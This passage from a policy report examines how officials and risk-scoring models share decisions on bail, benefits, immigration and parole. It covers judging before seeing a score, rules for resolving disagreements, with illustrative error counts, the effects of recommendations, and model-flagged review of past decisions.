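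All these results come from lay people making predictions. They did not have to decide whether anyone should go to jail, hear a lawyer's argument or answer for a mistake. The ranking of procedures was very similar on bail and loans, so it is less likely to be a fluke. Still, a court should treat it as a reason to test having judges make their own judgment before seeing the model's output, not as proof that this works for them.

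### Why judging first might help, and what it costs

The usual argument for having judges form a view before they see the model's score concerns anchoring, the tendency to start from a number one has just seen and adjust too little. A judge who sees a high score before opening the file may read everything in it as confirmation. Forming a view first makes the judge weigh the file without the score.

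Green and Chen's figures suggest that people who judged first gained more from practice than from seeing the model's estimate for the current case. On bail, their average accuracy was 0.772 before they saw that estimate and 0.782 after. About two-thirds of their advantage over unaided participants was present before they saw it. On loans, the share was about three-quarters. Their initial bail estimates also improved over the 40 cases. They repeatedly compared their own estimates with the model's, and seem to have learned some of what the model's estimates would have added.

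If so, an agency might get much of the benefit by training officials on old cases, without adding a step to every new one. But an official who has learned from the model is no longer fully independent of it and may share its mistakes. Agreement between the two is then weaker evidence that both are right.

The most obvious drawback is the extra time this takes. Judges in Kentucky often settle bail in a few minutes on the phone, and recording a provisional view, looking at the score and then reconsidering could make that considerably longer. A busy agency could require a first view in a random tenth of cases, which would give officials practice and managers a sample of judgements made without the score. The procedure also needs enforcing, because an official in a hurry can look at the score before filling in the "first" view. In Dane County, the lawyers also saw the score, so they would have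 had to avoid mentioning it until the commissioner had recorded a view.

Another drawback of having people judge first is that they may defend an answer they have just written down when they should change it. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, asked lay people to predict whether defendants in 50 real Florida cases would reoffend. Participants answered, saw a prediction from a program that was right 68% of the time, and could then revise their answer. The advice had only a small effect, mainly moving people towards predicting no new crime. Participants followed it more when they were paid to do so, but not when they were paid for correct answers or told the true outcome after each case. Since everyone answered before seeing the advice, we can't tell from this study whether commitment to a first answer explains the weak effect. Participants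 may have distrusted a program that was wrong about a third of the time.

A first view may also be more useful if the person who gives it doesn't have to reconcile it with the model's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared the usual arrangement, in which people see an AI's advice before deciding, with one that collects human and AI judgements separately and uses a tiebreaker when they differ. The separate judgements gave more accurate results, even when the advice came with explanations, except where people were no better than chance at the task. People who received advice were poor at telling good advice from bad and used it too little. An agency that asks for a first view should therefore consider who will compare it with the model's output (see "Deciding what follows when official and model disagree").

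The evidence from professionals comes mostly from medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, though clinicians working with the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone. So professionals can benefit even when they see the AI's opinion first, and a model may still help an agency that has no time for a two-step procedure. However, a doctor is usually looking for a diagnosis that later tests can confirm, while a judge deciding on bail also has to say how much risk is acceptable.

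A recorded first view also lets an agency count how often the model corrected an official's mistake and how often it misled an official who had been right. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) uses these two rates to describe how junior specialists responded to an AI's suggestions after making their own diagnosis. A net improvement of five cases in 100 could come from five corrections and no new errors, or from 20 corrections and 15 new errors, which should worry an agency more.

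If officials can converse with the model, the agency also has to keep their views from influencing its output. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested eight language models on simulated consultations based on published medical cases. Sharing a clinician's diagnosis or plan with the AI could make its advice better or worse. Similarly, if a benefits examiner types "this claim looks fraudulent" and then asks for a second opinion, the model may repeat the examiner's view. The agency can avoid this by generating and storing the model's output before the examiner enters anything. A fixed formula such as the PSA's doesn't have this problem because it uses only the listed facts.

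### Adding a recommendation to a score

Agencies often introduce a model's risk score and its recommendation together, so nobody can tell which of them changed officials' decisions. Kentucky introduced the score first, and *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses about 131,000 bail decisions made there between March 2011 and June 2013 to separate the two effects. A court employee scored each defendant on a points checklist and could tell the judge by phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law left the checklist unchanged but recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

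*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces a checklist that classed defendants with 14 or more points as high risk. A defendant got seven points for being accused of a new offence while another case was pending, two for a history of drug or alcohol abuse, two for earlier misdemeanour convictions, one for an earlier felony conviction, and one for being on probation or parole for a felony. For a defendant with all of these, who scored 13, the law recommended release without money bail. If the defendant also had no verified means of support, the score was 14 and the judge received no recommendation.

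After the law took effect, judges gave lenient bail (release without a payment) 12.7 percentage points more often just below that line than just above it. Not all of this gap came from the recommendation, because defendants just above the line were also labeled "high risk" and more of them had felony convictions. Those differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points.

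Albright makes one more correction, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. To find out how often they had been using it anyway, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap in lenient bail there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the level in about 80% of cases. The effect of the recommendation is then

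6.2 − 0.2 × L,

where L is the effect of the label "moderate" instead of "high". Albright's estimates put L between 0 and 8.1 points, so the recommendation accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants just above the line received lenient bail, so this is an increase of roughly 30 to 40% in borderline cases.

The recommendation also affected decisions when it gave judges no new information about risk. Judges could easily tell without a checklist that defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no points were low risk, yet the share of these defendants given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

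Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed who would take the blame. In Albright's model of the decision, a judge sets money bail when

chance of detention × cost of detaining < chance of misconduct × cost of a visible mistake.

The risk here is to the judge's reputation, because people can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then misses court or commits a crime. A recommendation to release lets the judge point to the legislature, which reduces the damage from such a mistake and leads the judge to release some people they otherwise wouldn't.

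The results fit this account, but also others. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they felt obliged to respect the legislature's wishes, or because agreeing was easier than giving a reason for disagreeing. Albright's comparison shows that recommendations do more than convey predictions, but it doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters to an agency thinking of copying Kentucky, because advice from a software supplier would lack the legislature's authority.

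The effect may also fade. Green and Chen cite earlier research in which Kentucky judges came to rely less on the tool, and there was no lasting increase in release. Defendants also did not benefit equally. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier paper in which Albright found that judges overrode the lenient default in favour of harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

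The cutoff of 14 was a policy choice. It qualified about 90% of defendants for a recommendation of lenient bail, although judges had been granting such bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculated that a cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. A legislature can therefore use a recommendation to make officials more lenient or stricter. An agency that wants only to inform its officials should show them the score without a recommendation.

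### Scores that change how much risk counts

Leaving out the recommendation does not make a score neutral. In a later experiment with 2,140 lay people, Green and Chen tested whether a risk score changes only how risky someone seems, or also how much weight people give to risk. Participants handled either bail cases or applications for government home-improvement loans. Avoiding risk competes with protecting defendants' liberty in the first task and with helping people who can't get an affordable bank loan in the second.

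Green and Chen showed the score to half the participants. In each half, about a quarter estimated risk and the rest made decisions. Asking the same people to do both would have drawn the deciders' attention to risk even without a score. Green and Chen used the average estimate for each case as a stand-in for the risk deciders perceived. They could then compare decisions made with and without the score about people who seemed equally risky.

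On loans, the refusal rate hardly changed, at 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it, even though the score reduced the average perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3%. Among applicants with a perceived risk of 30%, participants refused 8.7% when they had no score and 18.8% when they had one. In Green and Chen's simulation, the refusal rate was 14.9% if the score changed only participants' estimates of risk, and 8.3 points higher, at 23.2%, if it also changed how they weighed risk.

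In bail decisions, the score made people more sensitive to differences in risk. They detained fewer defendants with a perceived risk of 30% (a fall of 6.3 points) and more of those with a perceived risk of 60% (a rise of 8.7 points). Detention fell overall, but by less for Black defendants. In the simulation, the change in weighting widened the racial gap in detention from 5.6 to 7.5 points. The participants didn't seem to notice that they were giving risk more weight. A court might welcome the fall in detention but still object that nobody had chosen this change in weighting.

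The bail result has another possible explanation. Without a score, people probably disagree a good deal about how risky a given defendant is, so their decisions follow the average estimate only loosely. A score brings their estimates closer together, so their decisions would follow the average more closely even if nobody gave risk more weight. This would not explain the loan result, where people became stricter at the same perceived risk, so the loan result is the stronger evidence.

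An agency can look for such a shift by calculating scores for some months before showing them to officials. If refusals then rise among claimants with the same score, managers should find out why. The cause could be better information about those claimants or a stricter policy that no one has approved.

Agencies often leave gender and race out of a model so that it treats groups alike. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that this can backfire when the person using the model has mistaken beliefs about those groups. Suppose an official wrongly thinks that men score ten points higher than women on a test, and a model that ignores gender predicts 50 for people with a certain education. The official can accept that figure and still guess 55 for a man and 45 for a woman. If the model included gender and predicted 49 for men and 51 for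 women, its predictions would contradict the official's belief.

Gillis and colleagues found this pattern in preliminary results from a laboratory experiment in which people estimated others' performance in maths. When participants saw a combined average for men and women, they rated women lower on average, although women had in fact done better. When they saw separate averages, the gap was indistinguishable from zero. But a maths test measures performance fairly directly, whereas arrests also depend on what police do. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, separate estimates of the risk of arrest would carry that difference into the score. The law may also forbid using group membership at all.

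### When equally good models disagree

Showing a single score can hide how much it depends on the choice of model. Lee and colleagues built two models to predict which applicants a selective US university would admit. Both used the same method, but one was trained on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate overall, yet they gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. Routine retraining at a benefits agency could easily have the same effect, changing a claimant's score when nothing about the claimant had changed.

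Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment on 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 admissions round to test whether such differences affect decisions. Admissions officers saw a score from one of the two models, chosen at random. Where the models disagreed, applicants were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted if officers saw the higher score, but this difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The data rule out an effect larger than about one percentage point. However, the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so a one-point effect would still raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

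An increase of 30 to 40%, like the one Albright found in borderline cases in Kentucky, would fall just outside the range these results allow. The university's design may help explain the difference. It presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, with no recommendation or cutoff, and officers also had essays and letters of recommendation to read. But the settings differ in too many ways to credit any one of these features. Lee and colleagues also can't tell whether officers largely ignored the score or used it while making allowance for small differences.

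Officers saw only one score and weren't told when another model disagreed, so the experiment doesn't show whether telling people about uncertainty improves their decisions. Disagreement between models also gives officials different information from the confidence figures that brought no significant benefit in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. When two models both estimate a risk of about 50%, that estimate can be well founded. If one estimates 20% and the other 80%, the recorded facts don't settle the matter, and an examiner has more reason to interview the claimant. An agency that already maintains two versions of its model could show examiners both scores in a random half of cases and check whether they gather more evidence when the scores are far apart.

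## Deciding what follows when official and model disagree

Suppose a benefits examiner decides to refuse a claim and then learns that the model would award it. A disagreement rule determines what happens next. If the agency has no such rule, the examiner's refusal usually stands.

| Rule | What it costs | Which errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| The official prevails | Nothing extra | The model's errors, if the official notices them |
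| The model prevails | Nothing extra, but the official's reading of the file can't change the result | The official's errors |
| The official must give reasons | A few minutes per case | Decisions the official can't justify in writing |
| The official reconsiders | Another look by the same person | Slips and overlooked facts, but rarely mistaken beliefs |
| A second official decides afresh | Another full reading, and a delay | Errors peculiar to the first official or to the model |
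| A panel decides | Several readings and a longer delay | The same, with less risk that one reviewer gets it wrong |

An agency can combine these rules, for example by asking the official to reconsider and calling in a colleague only if the disagreement remains. An article by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton describes a roughly similar procedure for reading mammograms. If the software classifies a scan as probably cancerous or as uncertain, a radiologist reads it without knowing which. If the radiologist finds nothing, a scan classified as uncertain gets no further review. If the software classified it as probably cancerous, the radiologist gets a warning and looks again, or a colleague does. The radiologist can still overrule the software after that.

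This saves work by asking for a second look only when the software is fairly sure. A benefits agency could do the same by returning a refused claim to the examiner only if the model puts its chance of success above, say, 80%. (Tools that query a finished decision have a section of their own, "Checking decisions after an official has made them".)

### Counting the errors that remain

In an invented example, an official and a model judge the same 1,000 benefit claims, each with an agreed right answer, either "award" or "refuse". The official gets 200 wrong and the model 150. Their errors are independent, so the model is also wrong on 15% of the official's 200 errors, which is 30 claims.

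| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Official right | 680 | 120 |
| Official wrong | 170 | 30 |

They disagree in 170 + 120 = 290 cases. If the official always prevails, 200 errors remain, and if the model always prevails, 150 do. Now suppose a reviewer settles the disagreements and is right 80% of the time. The reviewer gets 58 of the 290 wrong, and nobody reviews the 30 cases in which official and model made the same mistake, so 88 errors remain. In general,

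errors left = shared errors + (1 − q) × disagreements,

where q is the share of disagreements the reviewer settles correctly. To beat following the model, the reviewer needs 30 + (1 − q) × 290 to be less than 150, which means being right in about 59% of the disagreements. That is simply how often the model is right in those cases (170 out of 290).

The official is right in 80% of all claims but in only 41% of the disagreements with the model (120 out of 290). If the two mostly disagree about hard claims, a reviewing colleague who is right 80% of the time overall will probably also do worse on these. An agency should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy on disputed claims before relying on their judgment.

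Asking the official to reconsider takes fewer resources. If the official corrects half of the 170 errors and wrongly abandons a fifth of the 120 right answers, 30 + 85 + 24 = 139 errors remain, slightly fewer than from following the model. But an official who switches to the model's answer in half of all disagreements, regardless of which is right, ends up with 175 errors.

If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, their majority verdict is right in 89.6% of cases. A panel like this would leave about 60 errors instead of the single reviewer's 88, but it needs 870 readings instead of 290, or about 21 extra readings for each further error it removes. Compared with following the model, the single reviewer removes one error for roughly every five readings. A panel is easier to justify for removing a child from their home than for a small benefit payment.

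### Errors that official and model share

Now suppose the official still makes 200 errors and the model 150, but they are both wrong in 100 cases.

| | Independent errors | 100 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 290 | 150 |
| Errors left if the reviewer is right 80% of the time | 88 | 130 |
| Accuracy the reviewer needs to beat the model | 59% | 67% |
| Errors left if the reviewer is always right | 30 | 100 |

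Review now leaves only 20 fewer errors than following the model would. Even a perfect reviewer would leave 100 errors, because the reviewer never sees cases on which the official and the model agree. The disagreement rate has fallen from 29% to 15% without either the official or the model becoming more accurate, so a manager might mistake the drop for an improvement.

The agency can tell the two situations apart by re-examining a random sample of cases on which official and model agreed. In a sample of 200, it would find about eight errors if the errors are independent and about 24 if 100 are shared. This check has to be more thorough than an ordinary decision, perhaps with new medical evidence, because an ordinary reviewer who is wrong 20% of the time would also object to about 38 correct decisions, which would outnumber the real errors.

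An official and a model can make the same errors because they rely on the same incomplete file. This is especially likely if the model learned from officials' past decisions. If examiners have long been too suspicious of claims based on pain, a model that learns to imitate them will also refuse those claims, and the agreement will seem to confirm that the refusals are correct. Amsterdam's Smart Check ran this risk because its training labels recorded investigators' opinions.

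There are still good reasons to learn from officials' decisions. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, studied the screening of calls to a child-protection hotline. A model that predicts only whether a child will be removed from home can miss families who need a visit and some other kind of help. They found cases that call workers treated as high risk but such a model did not. Their alternative learns from workers' decisions where they seem confident and consistent, and from recorded outcomes elsewhere. It identified these cases significantly more precisely.

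The method assumes that workers who agree are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that the workers may instead share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that no one can tell from the records alone whether they do. Such a model could help catch a tired worker who departs from what colleagues would normally do. But if the normal practice is wrong, the model will tend to match it, and a rule that sends disagreements for review will send few of those cases.

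### Rules that apply in one direction

Some disagreement rules require more work for one answer than for the other. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason only when they rejected the release recommendation, and a couple of words were enough. If a benefits agency required ten minutes of writing for each rejection, an examiner who rejected the model's output in all 290 disagreements would spend about 48 hours more on writing than one who always accepted it.

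Suppose the examiner saves time by deferring to the model in half of their disagreements, regardless of merit. This corrects 85 of the examiner's own errors but loses 60 right answers, half of the examiner's useful objections, so the total falls from 200 errors to 175. The total falls only because the model is more accurate than the examiner, though the agency might conclude that the duty to give reasons had made the examiner more thoughtful. With a model less accurate than the examiner, the same behaviour would increase errors.

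If officials must give reasons only when they reject the model's output, the agency has no record of why they accept it, so it has little chance of spotting automation bias.

The UK Home Office's immigration enforcement tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), may be an example. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the campaign group Open Rights Group, lists IPIC among the systems the Home Office is trying out or using, and says it helps prioritise and assess cases. The Home Office described IPIC more modestly to the ICO, the UK's information regulator, as part of a programme to digitise workflow and save staff time. The ICO let the Home Office withhold some material about the tool.

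In a statement published by Privacy International, a campaign group that complained to the regulator, lawyers whose clients' cases involved the tool say that officials sometimes accept its recommendations without giving any reasons. They add that officials use the tool in decisions about people in immigration detention. If officials must explain a rejection in writing, accepting is easier, as it was in Kentucky. The lawyers' statement is evidence only about acceptances, so it is not enough to show that officials must explain rejections but not acceptances.

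An agency can make the effort of accepting and rejecting the model's output more equal by having officials record an initial view. Whenever that view differs from the output, they write a sentence explaining their final decision, whichever answer they choose. If this takes too long, the agency can instead ask for reasons for every rejection and a random sample of acceptances.

Other one-way rules protect the person whose case is being decided. For example, an agency might review a disagreement only when the official's decision is harsher than the model's proposal. Suppose that half of the 1,000 claims deserve an award and half deserve a refusal, and that the official's errors and the model's errors are each split evenly between the two halves. The official's errors are independent of the model's, and the reviewer is again right 80% of the time.

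| Rule | Wrong refusals | Wrong awards | Cases reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official prevails | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Model prevails | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| Review every disagreement | 44 | 44 | 290 |
| Review only if the official refuses and the model would award | 32 | 112 | 145 |
| Award if either would award | 15 | 160 | 0 |

Reviewing only refusals takes half as many reviews as reviewing every disagreement. It leaves fewer wrong refusals, because the reviewer cannot overturn a correct award, but it leaves 68 more wrong awards.

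Judged by errors alone, reviewing only refusals is never the best rule in this example. If a wrong refusal is less than four times as bad as a wrong award, the agency does better to review every disagreement. If it is more than four times as bad, the agency does better to award whenever either the official or the model would. The argument for reviewing only refusals is that it needs fewer staff than reviewing every disagreement, and a person still makes every decision.

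Debevoise & Plimpton use skin cancer to illustrate a rule of acting when either the person or the model flags a case. A doctor and a machine are each right about 90% of moles but make different mistakes, so the clinic takes a biopsy if either suspects cancer. This can produce more errors in total but fewer missed cancers, and the biopsy then shows who was right. Awarding a benefit doesn't show whether the decision was right, so a wrong award may go unnoticed for years.

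### Asking a colleague for an opinion

An agency can show the official a colleague's opinion instead of letting a second official settle the case. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested this in three experiments with online workers. Each participant judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI model that was right about 15 of them. Some participants also saw another worker's answer as a second opinion.

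In the first experiment, which had 428 participants, those in the second-opinion groups saw another opinion every time. This made them less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong (over-reliance), but more likely to reject its advice when it was right (under-reliance). Accuracy did not change significantly.

Disagreement from the other worker made participants less likely to follow the AI whether or not the AI was right, and agreement did not make them more likely to follow it. They seem to have treated disagreement as a reason to distrust the AI without working out who was right.

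When the second opinions came from workers who usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about six. The AI had judged 15 of the 20 reviews correctly, so participants averaged about 0.9 fewer right answers on those and about 0.6 more on the five it had misjudged. If the two effects stayed the same size, second opinions would increase accuracy only with a model that was right less than about 66% of the time. The more accurate an agency's model is, the less reason the agency has to show officials a second opinion in every case.

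The second experiment, with 516 people, produced similar results when Lu and colleagues told participants that the second opinion came from another AI model. The opinions were the same ones from human workers, so the experiment tested only the effect of the label. A real second model might make different mistakes from a person, or repeat those of the first model.

In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants could request a second opinion, but fewer than two in five of those ever did. Under-reliance still rose across everyone who had the option. Lu and colleagues then looked at the 31 people who had requested second opinions at least once and got them from workers who usually agreed with the AI. Compared with similar people without the option, they followed wrong advice less often (47% of the time instead of 61%), without a significant increase in under-reliance. Their accuracy was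 73% instead of 69%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

That is weak evidence for offering second opinions on request. Lu and colleagues did not plan this comparison as their main test, and people who ask for help may be more careful in ways that matching by age or education doesn't capture. When the second opinions came from workers who often disagreed with the AI, participants who asked for them still rejected more good advice. The study also used film reviews, which have a known right answer, rather than public decisions.

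Letting officials ask a colleague only when in doubt is still worth testing in an agency, because it uses less of their colleagues' time. Participants asked slightly more often when the AI was wrong, as one would hope, but that difference could be due to chance. Managers would need to watch for officials who never ask.

An agency that wants a second opinion also has to choose whom to ask. De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski (2022), in *Doubting AI Predictions*, propose a way to find the expert most likely to disagree with a model. It starts with one model that has learned from the past decisions of all the experts. For the case in hand, it then calculates how the prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more,

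influence = change in the prediction ÷ change in that expert's weight,

for a very small change in weight. Suppose the model gives a claim a 70% chance of refusal. Giving more weight to one examiner's record would push that figure up, while giving more weight to either of two others would pull it down. The method picks the examiner whose record pulls it down most. If nobody's record pulls against the prediction, it can recommend asking nobody.

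A simpler approach is to build a separate model of each expert, but that requires many past decisions from each one. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the two approaches on 98 cases in which six physicians had each judged the quality of cervical images. When the physicians were divided, the influence method picked someone who disagreed with the model 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the separate models. The influence method also spread the requests more evenly among the physicians. The researchers did not test whether the extra opinions led to better decisions.

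Such a method could catch some errors that a disagreement rule misses. If the official and the model would both refuse a claim, a colleague who tends to judge such claims differently might notice a mistake. The method can't help when every official makes the same mistake.

The colleague's vote should also count for less than an ordinary second opinion, because someone chosen for being likely to object will often object even when the model is right. It would be safer to ask that person for the best argument against the decision and let the official evaluate it. Courts should be even more cautious, since choosing a judge by predicting how they will rule would defeat the purpose of assigning cases at random.

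### Whether the official should win by default

Debevoise & Plimpton object to rules on human review that imply the machine must be wrong whenever a person disagrees with it. The objection is sound as far as accuracy is concerned. When there are two possible answers, the official is right in most disagreements only if the official makes fewer errors overall than the model, since errors they share count equally against both. A test before adoption can therefore show whether the official's or the model's answer should stand by default on grounds of accuracy.

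For anyone who thinks needless bail is at least twice as bad as a missed arrest, the Dane County trial is a good reason to let the judge's decision stand there when the judge and the model disagree. Where a test favours the model, there needs to be some other reason to give the official the final decision.

The official has the strongest case for prevailing when they have information the model lacks. In the example with independent errors, suppose that in 80 of the 290 disagreements the official can point to a fact missing from the model's data, such as a recent hospital stay, and is right in 70 of those cases. In the other 210, the official is right only 50 times. If the official prevails in the 80 and the model in the 210, there are 10 errors in the first group and 50 in the second. Adding the 30 cases where both are wrong brings the total to 90, close to the 88 errors left by a reviewer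 who reads all 290 files.

If the 210 went to that reviewer instead, and the reviewer were still right 80% of the time on them, 82 errors would remain and a person would still be in charge of every decision. Either way, someone has to check that the fact is real and that the model didn't already use it, or officials will learn to cite one whenever they want their decision to stand. The figures 80 and 70 are invented. The later section "Finding out whether overrides help" covers evidence from real overrides.

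A rule that the model always prevails is hard to defend in the three settings considered here. Debevoise & Plimpton point to European data-protection law, which limits solely automated decisions that significantly affect people. An official who reads the file but can't change the result adds little to an automated decision. The firm's examples of machines that should prevail are software that blocks a dangerous email attachment and a lorry that stops when its driver falls asleep. In those cases a person may be impaired, there is little time, and a mistaken intervention does little harm. A judge deciding on bail usually has at least a few minutes, and mistakenly jailing someone does great harm.

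All these calculations depend on an agreed right answer. If the judge and the model disagree because the judge gives more weight to a defendant's liberty, counting errors can't settle which should prevail. Someone has to decide how much weight liberty deserves, and if the law gives that task to the judge, the model's better record at predicting missed hearings is no reason to take it away. The judge should still have to state the reason for disagreeing, so that an appeal court can tell whether the judge weighed liberty differently or misread the file.

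## Checking decisions after an official has made them

An agency can also let officials decide unaided, then use a model to pick out decisions for review. The official's judgement stays independent of the model, and reviewers spend their time only on the decisions the model picks.

The model can check a decision in two ways. It can compare the result with what colleagues would have decided. If a judge refuses a type of disability claim that other judges award nine times out of ten, the refusal deserves a second look even if the judge explained it well. The model can also check the written decision for defects, such as a missing finding or the use of a rule that doesn't apply to someone of the claimant's age. A decision can have these defects even when every colleague would have reached the same result.

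### Departures from what colleagues would decide

Review bodies can't give every case full attention, so they need a way to choose which cases get it. *Statistical Precedent* (Copus, 2020) describes how the US federal courts of appeals, whose caseload grew by 1,436% between 1960 and 2010, came to hand whole categories of appeal, such as those from people without a lawyer, to staff attorneys for a first decision.

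Laqueur and Copus (2020), in *Machines Finding Injustice*, propose choosing cases with a model instead. The model learns from the court's own past decisions and predicts the chance that a new case would end in, say, a grant of asylum. Each actual decision then gets a "degree of error",

degree of error = |decision − prediction|,

where the decision is 1 for a grant and 0 for a refusal. If the model puts the chance of a grant at 0.95 and the judge grants asylum, the degree of error is 0.05. If the judge refuses, it is 0.95, and the refusal goes near the top of the list for review.

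Laqueur and Copus interpret this number as the share of judges who would disagree with the decision. They leave out of the model anything that shouldn't affect the result, such as which judge heard the case, the time of day and how the previous few cases ended, so the prediction averages over the effects of these factors. They keep any other fact that improves the prediction, whether or not it is legally relevant. They use "error" to mean only a decision that most judges would think wrong. They defend relying on the majority partly with Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that if judges vote independently and are right more often than not, a majority of them is more likely to be right than any one judge.

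The number can mean something different, however. Suppose that judges grant 95 of 100 asylum claims that look alike in the records and refuse five. Perhaps 5% of judges would refuse any of these claims, and the five applicants were unlucky to get one of them. Or perhaps each of the five files contains a fact missing from the data, such as a serious conviction, and every judge would have refused. Either way, the model predicts 0.95 for all 100 claims and gives the five refusals a degree of error of 0.95. A reviewer should reverse all five if the cause was bad luck, but none if it was the missing facts. Copus concedes in a footnote that predictions can match the overall reversal rate and still be very inaccurate for individual cases.

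Where cases go to judges at random, an agency can at least check whether the result depends on which judge hears the case, by comparing how often judges refuse the same kind of claim. Hong, in a doctoral thesis on California parole hearings, found that the choice of commissioner significantly influences the result. Copus reports that at least 40% of civil appeals in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, could come out differently before a different panel. An agency can't tell from such figures which flagged cases other officials would have decided differently. To find out, it could ask several colleagues to decide a sample of flagged cases afresh, without telling them the original result.

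### Tests on appeals, and a plan for parole

Copus tried the method on the Ninth Circuit. He trained a model on 16,357 civil appeals decided between 1996 and 2010, then used it to predict the chance of reversal in 1,890 appeals from 2011 and 2012. The model used facts such as the subject of the case, the identity of the trial judge and the kind of lawyers involved, but not the legal arguments. Its AUC was about 0.70, within the range of pretrial tools in actual use.

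Copus used published decisions to test whether a high degree-of-error score marked doubtful ones. Decisions with higher scores more often had a dissent from a judge on the panel, and judges more often criticised them or went against them in later rulings. Among decisions with a score above 70%, 29% had a dissent.

Those results are encouraging, but judges may simply dissent more often when a panel reverses, which could explain part of the pattern. In the first version of the model, the predicted chance of reversal ran from 7% to 61%. A decision upholding the lower court therefore couldn't score above 61%, and any decision that scored above 70% had to be a reversal. Copus later refined the predictions, though probably not by enough to make much difference here.

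When one result is much rarer than the other, the decisions that depart most from a model's predictions will tend to be those with the rarer result. *The Recon Approach* (Bell, Hong and colleagues, 2021) reports that California's parole board scheduled 6,061 hearings in 2019 and granted parole in 1,184, about 20%. If a model seldom predicts release, most of the largest departures from its predictions will be releases. The governor's office already reviews every grant of parole but only a small fraction of denials, so a single list ranked by size of departure would send reviewers back to the decisions that already get the most scrutiny. A board can avoid this by ranking grants and denials separately.

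The choice matters to many people. Over 35,000 people in California, more than a quarter of the state's prisoners, are serving life sentences with the possibility of parole, according to Laqueur and Venancio's *A Computational Analysis of California Parole Suitability Hearings*.

Bell and colleagues have begun building a check for these hearings. Software extracts facts from the transcripts, such as the original crime, the time served and the number of rehabilitation programmes completed. One technique they describe finds each case's "nearest neighbours", the cases most like it on a chosen set of facts, and flags the decision if most of those cases were decided differently. A reviewer can read the neighbouring cases and judge whether they are alike, which makes a flag easier to check than a bare prediction. The flags go to the board's review unit, an outside auditor or lawyers preparing appeals,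 not to commissioners while they are deciding.

### Which objections to risk scores this avoids

Laqueur and Copus argue that using a model to choose cases for review avoids the most serious objections to algorithms in the law. They are largely right about measurement. A bail model predicts arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol, while a model of judges' decisions predicts something that courts record accurately. Every decided case also has a recorded decision, so the selective labels problem mostly disappears. The problem can still arise where many cases settle and the court doesn't record the terms.

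They also expect little gaming of the model, because a flag only gets a litigant another review, and a weak case would probably fail again. Courts could therefore publish the model. They see little threat to due process, since no court holds a full hearing in every case to decide which cases should get one.

That last argument holds if flags only add reviews. It is weaker if the score also makes some appeals harder to bring. Laqueur and Copus suggest, for example, that courts could raise filing fees as the estimated degree of error falls. An asylum seeker would then pay more to appeal because the court had refused many similar claims from other people. Laqueur and Copus intend the fee to let confident litigants get past a mistaken score, but that helps only those who can afford it.

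The hardest objection is that the whole body of past decisions may be biased. *Racial Disparities in Lifer Parole Outcomes* (2021), a study of more than 700 California hearings, found that Black candidates were less likely than white candidates to get parole. Suppose a board hears 500 candidates from each of two groups who are equally suitable for release, and releases 30% of the favoured group and 15% of the other. A model trained on these decisions to check new ones will predict the same two rates if it can tell the groups apart, whether from race itself or from facts correlated with it.

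| Decision | Number of people | Degree of error |
|---|---|---|
| Release, disfavoured group | 75 | 0.85 |
| Release, favoured group | 150 | 0.70 |
| Denial, favoured group | 350 | 0.30 |
| Denial, disfavoured group | 425 | 0.15 |

A reviewer working down this list starts by questioning the few releases in the disfavoured group and reaches that group's denials last. Ranking denials separately doesn't solve the problem, because the favoured group's denials still come first. If the model couldn't tell the groups apart, it would predict 22.5% for everyone. The check would then no longer add to the bias, but it still wouldn't detect it.

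Copus recognises this danger for people who appeal without a lawyer. If judges have stopped looking for good cases among these appeals, the model learns to predict that they will fail, and a wrongly rejected appeal gets a low score. Some of these appeals clearly do have merit, since the court reversed in 38% of those where the model put the chance of reversal above 20%. Copus suggests comparing them only with one another, giving extra attention to cases chosen at random, and asking panels of lawyers and professors to decide some cases afresh so that the model can learn from those decisions too. Comparing these appeals only with one another ensures that some of them get attention, but it can't reveal that the court is too dismissive of all of them. Random checks can reveal this if the people doing them don't share the court's habits.

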